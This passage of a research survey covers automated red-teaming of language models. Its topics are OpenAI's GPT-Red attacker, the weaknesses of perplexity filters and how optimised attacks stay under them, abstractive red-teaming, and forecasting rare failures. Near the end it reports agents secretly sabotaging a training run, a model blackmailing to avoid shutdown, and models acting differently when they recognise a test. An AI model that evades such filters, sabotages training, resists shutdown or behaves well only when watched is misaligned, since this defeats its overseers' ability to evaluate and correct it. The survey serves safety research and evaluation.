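Wallace and colleagues don't measure how natural such text is, and it is hard to judge. Tool outputs are full of timestamps, file paths and field names, so a polished English sentence can look more out of place there than a fragment of data. A fluency score designed for users' questions would therefore be a poor measure of naturalness here.

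Related attackers from the same project specialised in short prompts with unusual formatting, special characters or a mixture of languages. A strict fluency check might have removed many of these prompts. Some succeeded through a loophole in the scoring. In one case, a simple request for an answer in Chinese counted as a successful attack because the target's rules banned Unicode symbols and the scoring program treated Chinese characters as a violation. Allowing odd prompts therefore makes it more important to check whether a counted success is a real attack.

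### Results and use in training

According to OpenAI's July 2026 announcement, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of the scenarios in a replica of a public red-teaming competition, compared with 13 per cent for human testers. GPT-5.5, as an attacker, did about as well as the humans when it couldn't try drafts on the target and much better when it could, so some of GPT-Red's advantage comes from that access rather than its training.

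GPT-Red also attacked a working vending-machine business run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it achieved all three of its goals, which included cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. OpenAI reported the weaknesses to the operator. It keeps GPT-Red for internal use.

OpenAI generated the attacks mainly to train GPT-5.6, which it released in 2026. The strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct injections. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark for direct injections, it failed a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. OpenAI also tested whether the model had simply become less useful or more likely to refuse legitimate requests, and reports no loss of normal capabilities.

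GPT-5.6 failed more often on harder tests of indirect injection. Wallace and colleagues trained it on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept some datasets and all agentic coding tasks out of this training. On these tests, the model resisted between just over 50 and 89 per cent of the attacks.

GPT-5.6 resisted all the human-written attacks from the competition, which suggests that training on machine-written attacks can also protect against human-written ones. OpenAI didn't release a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red for comparison, and the model had other safety training. But in smaller controlled runs, targets became more robust when they trained against an attacker that was also learning than against a fixed one.

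## Perplexity filters: what they catch and what they miss

One reason to want fluent attack prompts is that a perplexity filter would block gibberish anyway. This reason matters more if such filters work well and many systems use them.

### Whole prompts and windows

The simplest filter averages log-probability over the whole prompt, so a long ordinary text can hide a short burst of nonsense. Suppose ordinary text has a log-probability of −3 per token and a nonsense ending has twenty tokens at −9 each. The filter blocks any prompt with a log-perplexity above 5 (a perplexity of about 150).

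| Prompt | Log-perplexity, whole prompt | Log-perplexity, worst ten-token window |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ordinary tokens, then the nonsense | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| 400 ordinary tokens, then the nonsense | 3.3 | 9.0 |
| 400 ordinary tokens, then a ten-token web address at −7 per token | 3.1 | 7.0 |

The whole-prompt filter blocks the short attack but passes the long one, although both contain the same nonsense. A windowed filter scores each short stretch of text separately and blocks the prompt if any stretch has too high a perplexity, so it blocks both attacks. It also blocks the harmless prompt with the web address.

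A windowed filter is more likely to raise a false alarm on a long prompt. If one in a thousand windows of ordinary text exceeds the threshold, and windows are independent, an ordinary prompt with forty windows has about a 4 per cent chance of being flagged.

The length of the window matters too. A hundred-token window that contained all the nonsense in the example would average 4.2 and pass, while a one-token window reacts to any single surprising word. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) found that the best length was 1, 10 or 15 tokens depending on the model, and that 20 was consistently worse. Google DeepMind got its best results on emails with a length of 20, so a developer probably has to tune the window to the system.

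### Setting the threshold

One way to set the threshold is to take the highest perplexity in a set of prompts that the filter should let through. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, used AdvBench, a set of harmful requests in plain English. Their filter therefore passes all those requests by design. It screens only for strange wording and leaves the target model to refuse the rest. A threshold set this way also depends entirely on the one prompt with the highest perplexity.

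The alternative is to choose an acceptable false-positive rate, the share of harmless prompts that the filter wrongly flags. *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (2026) uses 735 prompts from real users to set thresholds for rates of 1 and 5 per cent. At 1 per cent, the threshold depends on the seven or so prompts with the highest perplexity. The set is too small to find the threshold for a rate of 0.1 per cent.

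A busy service may need a false-positive rate as low as 0.1 per cent, because attacks are rare. Suppose a thousand out of a million prompts are gibberish attacks and the filter catches them all. If its false-positive rate is 9 per cent, it also flags about 90,000 harmless prompts, so only about one alarm in ninety is real. At 0.1 per cent, about half of the alarms are real.

### The 2023 tests

Jain and colleagues ran the best-known early test of these filters. They took attacks from GCG, a gradient-based search that appended twenty tokens of nonsense to a harmful request, and scored the prompts with five chat models of about 7 billion parameters. At most 1 per cent of the attacks passed the whole-prompt filter, and none passed a filter that scored ten-token windows.

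Jain and colleagues report that the filters also flagged ordinary instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark. On average, the whole-prompt filter flagged 6 per cent of them and the windowed filter 9 per cent. The rate varied widely with the scoring model. The windowed filter flagged 2.5 per cent with one model and 16 per cent with another.

They called perplexity filtering "heavy-handed" and thought it untenable to drop so many harmless requests. But they suggested sending flagged prompts to another defence instead of discarding them. A false alarm then takes some computing time, but the user still gets an answer.

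Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, examined the false alarms more closely by scoring about 1,400 GCG attacks and 175,000 ordinary prompts with GPT-2. Nearly 90 per cent of the attacks had a perplexity above 1,000, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. These were mostly single words or short phrases, especially ones with code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. A perplexity filter might therefore block text like the hurried parent's message about a nut-free cake.

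The best simple perplexity threshold was almost exactly 1,000. Alon and Kamfonas then trained a small classifier on each prompt's perplexity and length in tokens, and report that this resolved the false positives. Length helps because the GCG attacks were long, with a full request followed by a suffix, while the ordinary prompts with extreme perplexity were usually short.

The classifier caught 355 of the 359 working-style GCG attacks in the test set. It missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks, which had perplexity similar to that of ordinary text. It might also do badly on short nonsense, such as the six-token prompts from Wichers and colleagues' gradient search, because it learned to associate high perplexity in a short prompt with harmless users.

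### A common limit based on word pairs

Each of these filters depends on a particular language model, so a prompt may be within the limit for one model and far outside it for another. This makes it hard to compare attacks across studies. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) proposes a single threat model, or statement of what an attacker is allowed to do, for all targets. It limits both the computing power an attack may use and how unusual its text may be.

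The yardstick is a bigram model of the kind that scored the restaurant enquiry in the first section:

p(next | previous) = count(previous, next) / count(previous)

The filter calculates probabilities from counts of how often two tokens occur together in a trillion tokens of text, so anyone can check why a prompt fails. It moves a window of eight tokens along the prompt and uses a threshold that lets 99.9 per cent of normal text through. Because the filter only uses neighbouring tokens, a meaningless sentence can pass if every pair of words in it is common.

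The strongest attack's average success rate fell only from 89 to 82 per cent when it was adapted to the limit on unusual text. Even under the limit, attacks that optimise their text directly did better than those designed to be fluent.

The tests also show how much a filter's false-positive rate depends on the text used to set the threshold. The filter rejected 29 per cent of German text and 68.7 per cent of Finnish, so a company using the same threshold for a service in Finland would block most of its users' messages.

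A filter that uses a neural language model can make the opposite mistake. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of guardrails, tested one on 315 harmful prompts in Bengali, and the filter let all of them through. It computed perplexity with Llama 2, which splits Bengali script into many small pieces. Each piece may be easy to predict from the ones before it, which would keep the average perplexity low.

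### Attacks that stay under the limit

Jain and colleagues also optimised the attack for low perplexity. In 2023, the available search methods couldn't produce text that was both effective and predictable enough to pass the filter. The researchers warned that better methods might change this, and later methods did. The N-gram study reports attack success of 90 per cent without a filter and 62 per cent under each of three perplexity filters, so the filters helped but most attacks still worked.

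More recent results vary with the attack. In the October 2026 study that used 735 real prompts, about a third of the successful prompts from one method passed the filter at a 1 per cent false-positive rate. Wang and colleagues put a whole-prompt filter in front of Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model, and tried nine kinds of attack. The filter let through 62 per cent of the GCG attacks and every attack of the other eight kinds, including human-written jailbreaks and conversations that approach a harmful request gradually. Overall, the attacks succeeded about 24 per cent of the time with or without the filter.

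The 62 per cent for GCG is far from the near-zero pass rate that Jain and colleagues reported. Both teams set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a set of harmful requests, but they used different sets, and one odd request could raise the threshold considerably. The attacks were also optimised against different models. Developers therefore shouldn't expect perplexity filters in general to match the near-complete detection reported in 2023, which came from one set-up.

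Alshaalan and Rodrigues built a harder test. For each of six models, they collected 1,012 attacks, most of them from methods designed to produce fluent text, and chose 1,012 harmless prompts with a similar spread of perplexities. By design, filtering on whole-prompt perplexity did no better than guessing. The best windowed filters had F1 scores between 0.74 and 0.83. F1 balances the share of attacks caught against the share of flagged prompts that are attacks, and flagging every prompt would score 0.67.

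Their own detector looks for a lasting change within the prompt. For each token, it measures how uncertain the model is about what comes next and compares this with the model's usual uncertainty while reading the developer's instructions. If Z is the difference, in units of the usual variation, the detector keeps a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + Z)

In ordinary text, Z fluctuates around zero and the total keeps returning to zero. If forty tokens are each 0.5 units more uncertain than usual, no single window looks remarkable, but the total reaches 20. The detector raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

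On Llama 2 7B, this raised the F1 score from 0.74 to 0.82. Applying the same running total to the ordinary token log-probabilities gave 0.87. So much of the weakness of perplexity filters comes from how they combine the scores, and a better filter can detect some fluent attacks. But Alshaalan and Rodrigues didn't test attacks optimised against the new detector, and they note that attackers might learn to keep the change small.

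### What deployed systems use

Companies rarely publish a full list of the checks on their models' inputs, but the available evidence suggests that they rely mainly on classifiers of meaning, which are models trained or instructed to judge what a prompt asks for or what a reply contains. Wang and colleagues describe input guardrails as having moved from measuring perplexity to detecting harmful meaning, and more recently to using language models that reason about the user's intent.

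NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit still offers two perplexity checks, which its *Jailbreak Protection* documentation says developers have to switch on. One scores the beginning and end of a prompt, where a nonsense suffix would stand out. The other divides the prompt's length by its perplexity, a ratio that is highest for long, predictable text, so it is better suited to catching elaborate human-written jailbreaks than gibberish. NVIDIA's tutorial *Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* says the perplexity scores come from a large version of GPT-2, a model family from 2019. The toolkit also supports *NemoGuard JailbreakDetect*, a trained classifier that NVIDIA describes as ready for commercial use.

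Google DeepMind tested both approaches as defences for Gemini against prompt injection in emails. Shi, Lin and colleagues report in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) that whole-text filters detected 68 to 90 per cent of gibberish attacks while flagging at most 1 per cent of harmless emails. Filters using twenty-token windows detected 90.5 per cent, with a false-positive rate of 0.5 per cent. The filters did poorly against readable attacks. The researchers also warn that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, and AI agents read a lot of all three.

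Their strongest defence is a classifier that checks whether the action the agent is about to take plausibly follows from the user's request, without using the email's text. If the user asked for a summary and the agent is about to send an email, the classifier can flag the action, whether the injection was gibberish or polished prose. It may fail when the injected action resembles the request, for instance when the user asked the agent to forward some emails and the injection changes the recipient.

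Classifiers based on meaning also miss many attacks. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the best one missed 14 per cent on average, while Meta's Llama Guard missed 70 per cent when given only the prompts. The perplexity filter missed 96 per cent. But it had the fewest false alarms of the thirteen guardrails on a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, which makes sense, since it doesn't measure what a request is about. It also added almost no delay.

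Because perplexity and similar scores take so little compute, a developer can use them to decide which prompts to send to a more compute-intensive classifier. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tried this with their detector on 17,297 prompts, of which 4 per cent were attacks. It cut calls to Llama Guard by 17 to 22 per cent at the settings with the best F1 scores. But every attack in the test had an optimised suffix. A harmful request in plain English might not trigger the detector, and it would then never reach Llama Guard. Jain and colleagues suggest giving flagged prompts extra checks, which avoids this problem if all other prompts still get the usual ones.

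### Do filters make gibberish attacks unimportant?

A developer who tests only fluent attacks because a perplexity filter should block the rest has to know that the filter will be in place. The company that runs a chatbot can know this, but an outside tester usually can't. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a filter.

Perplexity filters also block some harmless prompts. A company that can't accept blocking one in ten of them will raise the threshold, which lets more gibberish through. A filter that works well on short English questions may raise too many false alarms to be usable for a coding assistant or a service with Finnish customers. If the company switches it off for those users, gibberish attacks become a threat again.

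Even a good filter is unlikely to stop every attempt by someone who keeps trying. If it detects 90.5 per cent of gibberish attacks, as in Google's test, and an attacker sends fifty different ones, the chance that at least one gets through is 99 per cent, assuming that the attempts are independent. Dozens of alarms from one account should attract attention, so the filter is more useful if somebody monitors them. An attacker who knows about the filter can also optimise against it, and such attacks still succeeded 62 per cent of the time in the N-gram study.

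Text can clearly fall well short of good English and still pass a perplexity filter with a threshold of 1,000. That threshold allows a log-perplexity of up to 6.9. Although scores from different models aren't strictly comparable, 6.9 is about the average for Wichers and colleagues' fine-tuned attacker, whose prompts were only partly coherent.

Perplexity filters are therefore a better reason to limit a prompt's perplexity than to reward lowering it. Once a prompt is under the limit, making it more predictable does not help it pass the filter, so ASTPrompter's text has lower perplexity than a filter requires. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker that starts from a pretrained language model may not need even the limit.

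A developer whose system already uses a filter can put it in the attacker's training loop and give blocked prompts no reward. The attacker then learns to write prompts that pass this filter, whether or not they are fluent. A second run without the filter would show how much of the system's apparent safety depends on the filter.

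## Abstractive red-teaming: searching for kinds of query that users really send

A test prompt can be fluent and sensible even if no user will ever type it. The ordinary thirty-token question in the first section's example has a log-likelihood of −90, which means the scoring model gives it a probability of e⁻⁹⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻⁴⁰. If users' messages followed that model's distribution, the expected number of times that exact question would appear in a billion messages is about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Some short messages do recur. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that 3 per cent of the WildChat conversations it sampled consisted only of a greeting, but an attacker trained for success is unlikely to produce greetings.

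The numbers look very different if the target fails on a whole kind of message. Suppose one query in 100,000 belongs to some category, and the target fails on 20 per cent of the queries in it. Then

expected failures = queries × share in the category × failure rate

and a billion queries produce 10⁹ × 10⁻⁵ × 0.2, or 2,000 failures.

*Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) searches for categories of query instead of individual prompts. The researchers did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In their view, fixed sets of test questions are too weak, because they contain far fewer queries than a real deployment receives and miss rare failures. They consider methods that optimise single prompts, such as investigator agents, too narrow, because these find finely tuned wordings that users are unlikely to send.

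The second criticism holds only if the failures depend on the exact wording. If a target also fails on most paraphrases of an optimised prompt, the prompt is a sample from a larger category, and its own tiny probability doesn't matter. Rahn and colleagues say that behaviour found by optimising single prompts is sensitive to wording, but they don't test this. Transluce deals with the same problem after the search, by grouping similar prompts into patterns in its WeirdChat catalogue.

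### A trained planner and a frozen writer

A category here is a plain-English description of a query, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." Each sentence describes one attribute of the query, which can be its subject, language, tone or format.

Rahn and colleagues collected 1.4 million real queries from public datasets, keeping only the first message of each conversation. About half came from WildChat and a third from LMSYS-Chat-1M, two collections of real chats. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then listed ten attributes of every query, and the researchers combined some of these into categories of one to four attributes. They fine-tuned two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model on this data. One copy, the category generator, learned to write categories like those in the data, and the other, the query generator, learned to write a query that fits a given category.

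In Category-Level RL (CRL), the main search method, the category generator is the attacker. It proposes a category, the query generator writes sixteen queries that fit it, the target answers them, and a judge scores each answer. The category's reward depends on those sixteen scores. Training updates the category generator but not the query generator.

Because the query generator is frozen, the reward contains no term for realism and doesn't need the penalties that other attackers use. If a strange spelling makes the target fail, the category earns more reward that time, but training can't teach the query generator to repeat the spelling. The category generator can still specify odd text, since "The query contains a spelling mistake" is a valid attribute. Even then, the query generator should produce the kinds of mistake it learned from real messages.

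Rahn and colleagues report a category's average score, but they train on the highest of its sixteen scores because this led to categories with better averages. One possible reason is that the highest score picks up rare failures. If 5 per cent of a category's queries produce failures, a sample of sixteen will include at least one failure 56 per cent of the time, so the category generator is often rewarded while failures are still rare. At a failure rate of 20 per cent, the chance rises to 97 per cent, so there is less to gain from raising the failure rate further.

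### Filtering out queries that ask for trouble

Left to itself, the search often finds people trying to jailbreak the target. A user who demands insults and gets them has found a fault, but the researchers were more interested in models that misbehave after an innocent question. They therefore trained a filter model to compare two queries and judge which one asks for bad behaviour more explicitly. With x as the query, y as the reply and f(x) as the filter's score for innocuousness, the reward becomes

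r(x, y) if f(x) ≥ τ, and r_min otherwise

where r is the judge's score and r_min is a low fixed value. A low threshold τ allows malicious queries, and a high one allows only innocuous queries.

This filter acts on individual queries, so if the filtered runs also trained on the highest of sixteen rewards, a category could keep its full reward even after the filter rejected fifteen of its sixteen queries. Training on the average reward would prevent this.

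The alternative search algorithm, Query-Category Iteration (QCI), involves no training. It keeps a pool of the five queries that have drawn the worst replies so far. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reads them and writes five attributes they share. QCI then builds new categories from random subsets of these attributes: forty with one attribute, forty with two, and so on up to five, plus forty unrelated categories from the category generator. It tries one query from each of these 240 categories and adds any query that scores high enough to the pool.

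Testing subsets helps show which attributes matter. If the five best queries all ask for a numbered list about tax, some of the new queries will ask for a list about something else, and others will ask about tax without a list. The queries that still cause failures go on to the next round. Each search settles quickly on one area, so Rahn and colleagues run fifteen in parallel and report the best category overall.

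### Scores against random sampling

The seven target models, all released in 2024 or 2025, had to follow twelve principles. For example, the assistant should not be sexist or claim to have a childhood. Rahn and colleagues adapted the principles from a 2023 version of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave. They tested all twelve on Llama 3.1 8B, and four of them on Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 30B and GPT-4.1-Mini too. The three Claude models appear only in examples.

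Each run sent 102,400 queries to the target, enough to try 6,400 categories with sixteen queries each. For comparison, the researchers drew categories at random from the untrained category generator and kept the best one. The table gives the best category's score, averaged over three runs.

| Target | Principle broken | Random sampling | CRL | QCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No AI supremacy | 2.87 | 11.7 | 10.9 |
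| Llama 3.1 8B | No support for illegal activity | −2.25 | 3.21 | 1.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No religious discrimination | −0.90 | 4.84 | 5.32 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | No AI supremacy | 1.46 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | No support for illegal activity | −1.63 | 2.40 | 2.13 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | No abuse of the user | −1.06 | 7.75 | 3.26 |

Both algorithms beat random sampling in every case. On Llama, CRL found a higher-scoring category than QCI for eleven of the twelve principles, while QCI needed fewer queries to find good categories.

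The scores for each principle come from a separate judge, trained on pairs of exchanges to predict which one breaks the principle more badly. A difference of 2 between two scores corresponds to a predicted probability of about 88 per cent that the higher-scoring exchange is the worse one. Scores for different principles aren't comparable. No particular score marks the point where a violation begins, so the table doesn't give a failure rate for calculating expected failures.

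It also doesn't measure how well the search finds innocent queries, because Rahn and colleagues switched the filter off for these comparisons. In one run, the best category that CRL found for getting GPT-4.1-Mini to abuse the user had more than ten attributes, including strong profanity in Spanish and explicit instructions to be rude.

### What turned up with the filter on

One category is Russian-language queries asking for a set number of bad things about Paris, based on tourists' complaints. Claude 3.5 Haiku often listed "aggressive migrants", and a language model acting as judge classified 29 per cent of the replies as presenting migrants as a problem. When Rahn and colleagues changed the language, city, source of complaints or format, one at a time, the rate fell in every case. Someone planning a holiday could easily send such a query, but a tester writing questions by hand would be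 unlikely to think of that combination.

Another category consists of requests for a list of prison survival tools with brief descriptions. GPT-4.1-Mini's lists included improvised blades, lockpicks and home-made alcohol, though one of the three printed replies listed only things like mental resilience. These lists are less clearly failures, because the principle forbids encouraging illegal behaviour, and a list of things that prisoners make could be a factual answer or material for a novel. A judge trained only to pick the worse of two replies can't determine whether such a list is a failure.

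The same doubt applies to the sexist and racist 1950s-style advertisements that Llama wrote when asked to portray the period's attitudes authentically. In that example, the writer's queries also don't all fit the planner's category, which specifies the early twentieth century, because two of the three printed queries ask about the 1950s. Calculating expected failures requires the share of users who send the queries that the researchers tested, and the category's description may not match those queries closely.

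### Does anything keep the categories common?

The reward doesn't account for how many users send queries in a category. CRL also has no KL penalty. Such a penalty might have kept the category generator close to the categories it learned from real data, but Rahn and colleagues tried one and found that it made training unstable. They rely on the query generator to keep the categories coherent.

Without such a term, narrowing a category can raise the reward. CRL adds attributes as the reward rises, and some of its final categories have ten or more. In one test, the researchers removed attributes at random from a five-attribute category that led Claude Opus 4.1 to suggest crimes as business ideas. The average score fell steadily as the category became broader.

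Suppose that a category with two attributes describes one query in a hundred, and that each further attribute cuts that share by a factor of ten. The failure rates here are also invented.

| Attributes | Share of queries | Failure rate | Expected failures in a billion queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 5,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 10 million | 30% | 30 |
| 10 | 1 in a trillion | 90% | 0.0009 |

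A search for the highest failure rate picks the bottom row, although the top row matters most to users. Actual shares would fall more slowly than shown here because real attributes overlap. For example, someone who asks for a list often says how long it should be. But a category with enough attributes can become almost as specific as a single prompt. QCI limits this problem by using at most five attributes per category.

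Long categories also make it less certain that the queries are realistic. The query generator learned from categories with at most four attributes, so a description with more than ten is unlike anything in its training data. Rahn and colleagues acknowledge that the queries become more alike late in a CRL run. In the example with Spanish profanity, the query generator wrote a message demanding hostility in capital letters.

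Rahn and colleagues don't report how often any of their categories occurs in real traffic. They liken random sampling to simulating a deployment, and they take their algorithms' advantage over it as evidence that the algorithms find realistic failures efficiently. But a large advantage also suggests that the categories they find are rare. Three random runs on Llama tried about 19,200 categories, and their best average scores for AI supremacy were around 3, compared with nearly 12 for CRL. Categories as bad as CRL's are therefore probably rarer than one in several thousand of those that the untrained generator writes.

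The researchers could have estimated how common a category is by having a language model label a large sample of their 1.4 million queries as inside or outside it. A category that makes up one in 100,000 queries would have about 14 members in the full collection, while one that makes up one in ten million would probably have none. The estimate would be rough because they removed exact duplicates, which lowers the count of short messages that many people send.

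WildChat may also differ from current traffic. Sheahan and Carroll, of OpenAI, had recent models answer about 100,000 WildChat conversations and compared the failure rates with those in OpenAI's own traffic. The WildChat rates were off by a factor of about three on average, which is surprisingly close for data two to three years old. But the errors were about 37 times as large for the failures most connected with tools and longer tasks as for the rest.

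### Forecasting failures that testing hasn't reached

A developer may also want to know how bad the worst query will be among the millions or billions still to come. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, before Jones worked on abstractive red-teaming. A query that seems safe may still have a small chance of drawing a bad reply, which they call the query's elicitation probability, p. A test set that drew no bad replies can therefore still be informative, because some of its queries had a higher p than others.

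They convert each probability into a score

ψ = −log( −log p )

and look at the ten highest scores in the test set. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that for high scores

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Fitting a straight line to the ten points gives a and b, and extending the line gives the score that one query in a million should exceed. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p for the worst query by a constant factor, where p is the original probability.

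Suppose one test query in a hundred has a p of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in a thousand has a p of at least 10⁻⁴. Then −log p has shrunk to two thirds of its value, and the forecast is that it will shrink by the same ratio with each further tenfold step in rarity.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | Test |
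| 10,000 | 0.002 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.017 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 0.065 | Forecast |

A deployment can also be risky when no single query is likely to elicit a bad reply. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting one, the chance of at least one bad reply is 63 per cent.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, with Claude models from 2024 and their base models as targets. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to predict the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000. However, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 per cent figure, the remaining forecasts missed by at least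 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. A low forecast gives a developer false confidence. In most of these tests, p was the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which a program can calculate without generating any replies. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku instead sampled whole replies and checked them for a keyword. In 75 per cent of cases in that test, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

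The method's main assumption is that the test queries come from the same source as the later ones. In the misuse experiments, another language model wrote all the test queries from a fixed instruction, so the accuracy figures don't show how well the method would work on real users' messages. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on WildChat messages marked as toxic, measuring risk as the probability that the reply starts with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast risk for the worst message was too low. They point out that the forecast may be much too low when the test set lacks a rare kind of input that later appears in use. Scores on common inputs may carry no information about the rare kind.

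Abstractive red-teaming looks for those missing kinds of input, so the two methods could complement each other. A developer could search for bad categories, estimate how common each one is, and then forecast the worst query in each. Adding a category's queries to the test set without adjusting for how common they are would make the forecast too high. Measuring p by sampling many replies per query also takes a lot of compute, although newer methods need less. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses such a method to estimate risks for individual queries and then applies extreme value theory to unseen queries.

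Companies with access to real conversations can use them to test a model more directly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations from users of earlier ChatGPT models who had allowed this use of their data, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. The share of bad replies forecasts the failure rate after release, and it already reflects how often users send each kind of query. In the 13 cases where a failure rate later changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the method predicted the direction of change 12 times, compared with 7 for a set of prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before.

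Replaying traffic finds only failures common enough to appear in the sample, so it can't replace a search. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a million replayed conversations.

### When the target recognises a test

Realistic queries matter even if few users would send them, because a target that recognises an artificial test may behave differently than it does in use. If it does, the measured failure rate is wrong even for the exact queries in the test. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Anthropic's update on harmful behaviour by AI agents. They placed models in simulated jobs with access to files, messages and code. In one scenario, an AI research agent could secretly alter a training run it objected to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of 20 runs that the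 situation might be an evaluation.

These runs don't show whether suspicion changed Gemini's behaviour. It secretly sabotaged the training run in 7 of the 12 runs where it voiced suspicion and 4 of the 8 where it didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Lynch and colleagues also describe. In an older scenario where a model can blackmail someone to avoid a shutdown, Sonnet 4.5 never did. When researchers suppressed the internal representations associated with recognising an evaluation, its blackmail rate rose to about 7 per cent. The suppression might also have affected other behaviour, but the result suggests that a perfect score can partly reflect the model's awareness of the test.

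Fluent wording does little to hide the fact that a prompt is a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 its own earlier conversations and had it classify each one as real use or an evaluation. It labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of conversations from standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of replayed ones. The clues were mostly in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file with a particular name. A perplexity score would not detect these clues, and an attacker with a KL penalty could still reproduce them in fluent English.

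A short question about Paris probably gives a target fewer clues that it is being tested than an elaborate simulated job does, but Rahn and colleagues don't report how often their targets recognised a test. Recognising a test is also a concern under the worst-case argument for prompt injection, where it doesn't matter how many people would send a text. A target that resists an injection because it looks like a red-teaming exercise may still obey a real attacker's text that doesn't.

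One partial remedy is to discard runs that are unrealistic or in which the target seems aware of the test. Anthropic did this with Bloom, a tool that writes many scenarios to measure how often a model shows a particular behaviour. In a study of whether models favour themselves when making decisions, discarding these runs raised the measured rate of self-favouring. Lynch and colleagues likewise chose their main examples from runs in which the target voiced no suspicion. They caution that a model can recognise a test without writing anything about it, and a filter that reads only the transcript will miss those cases.
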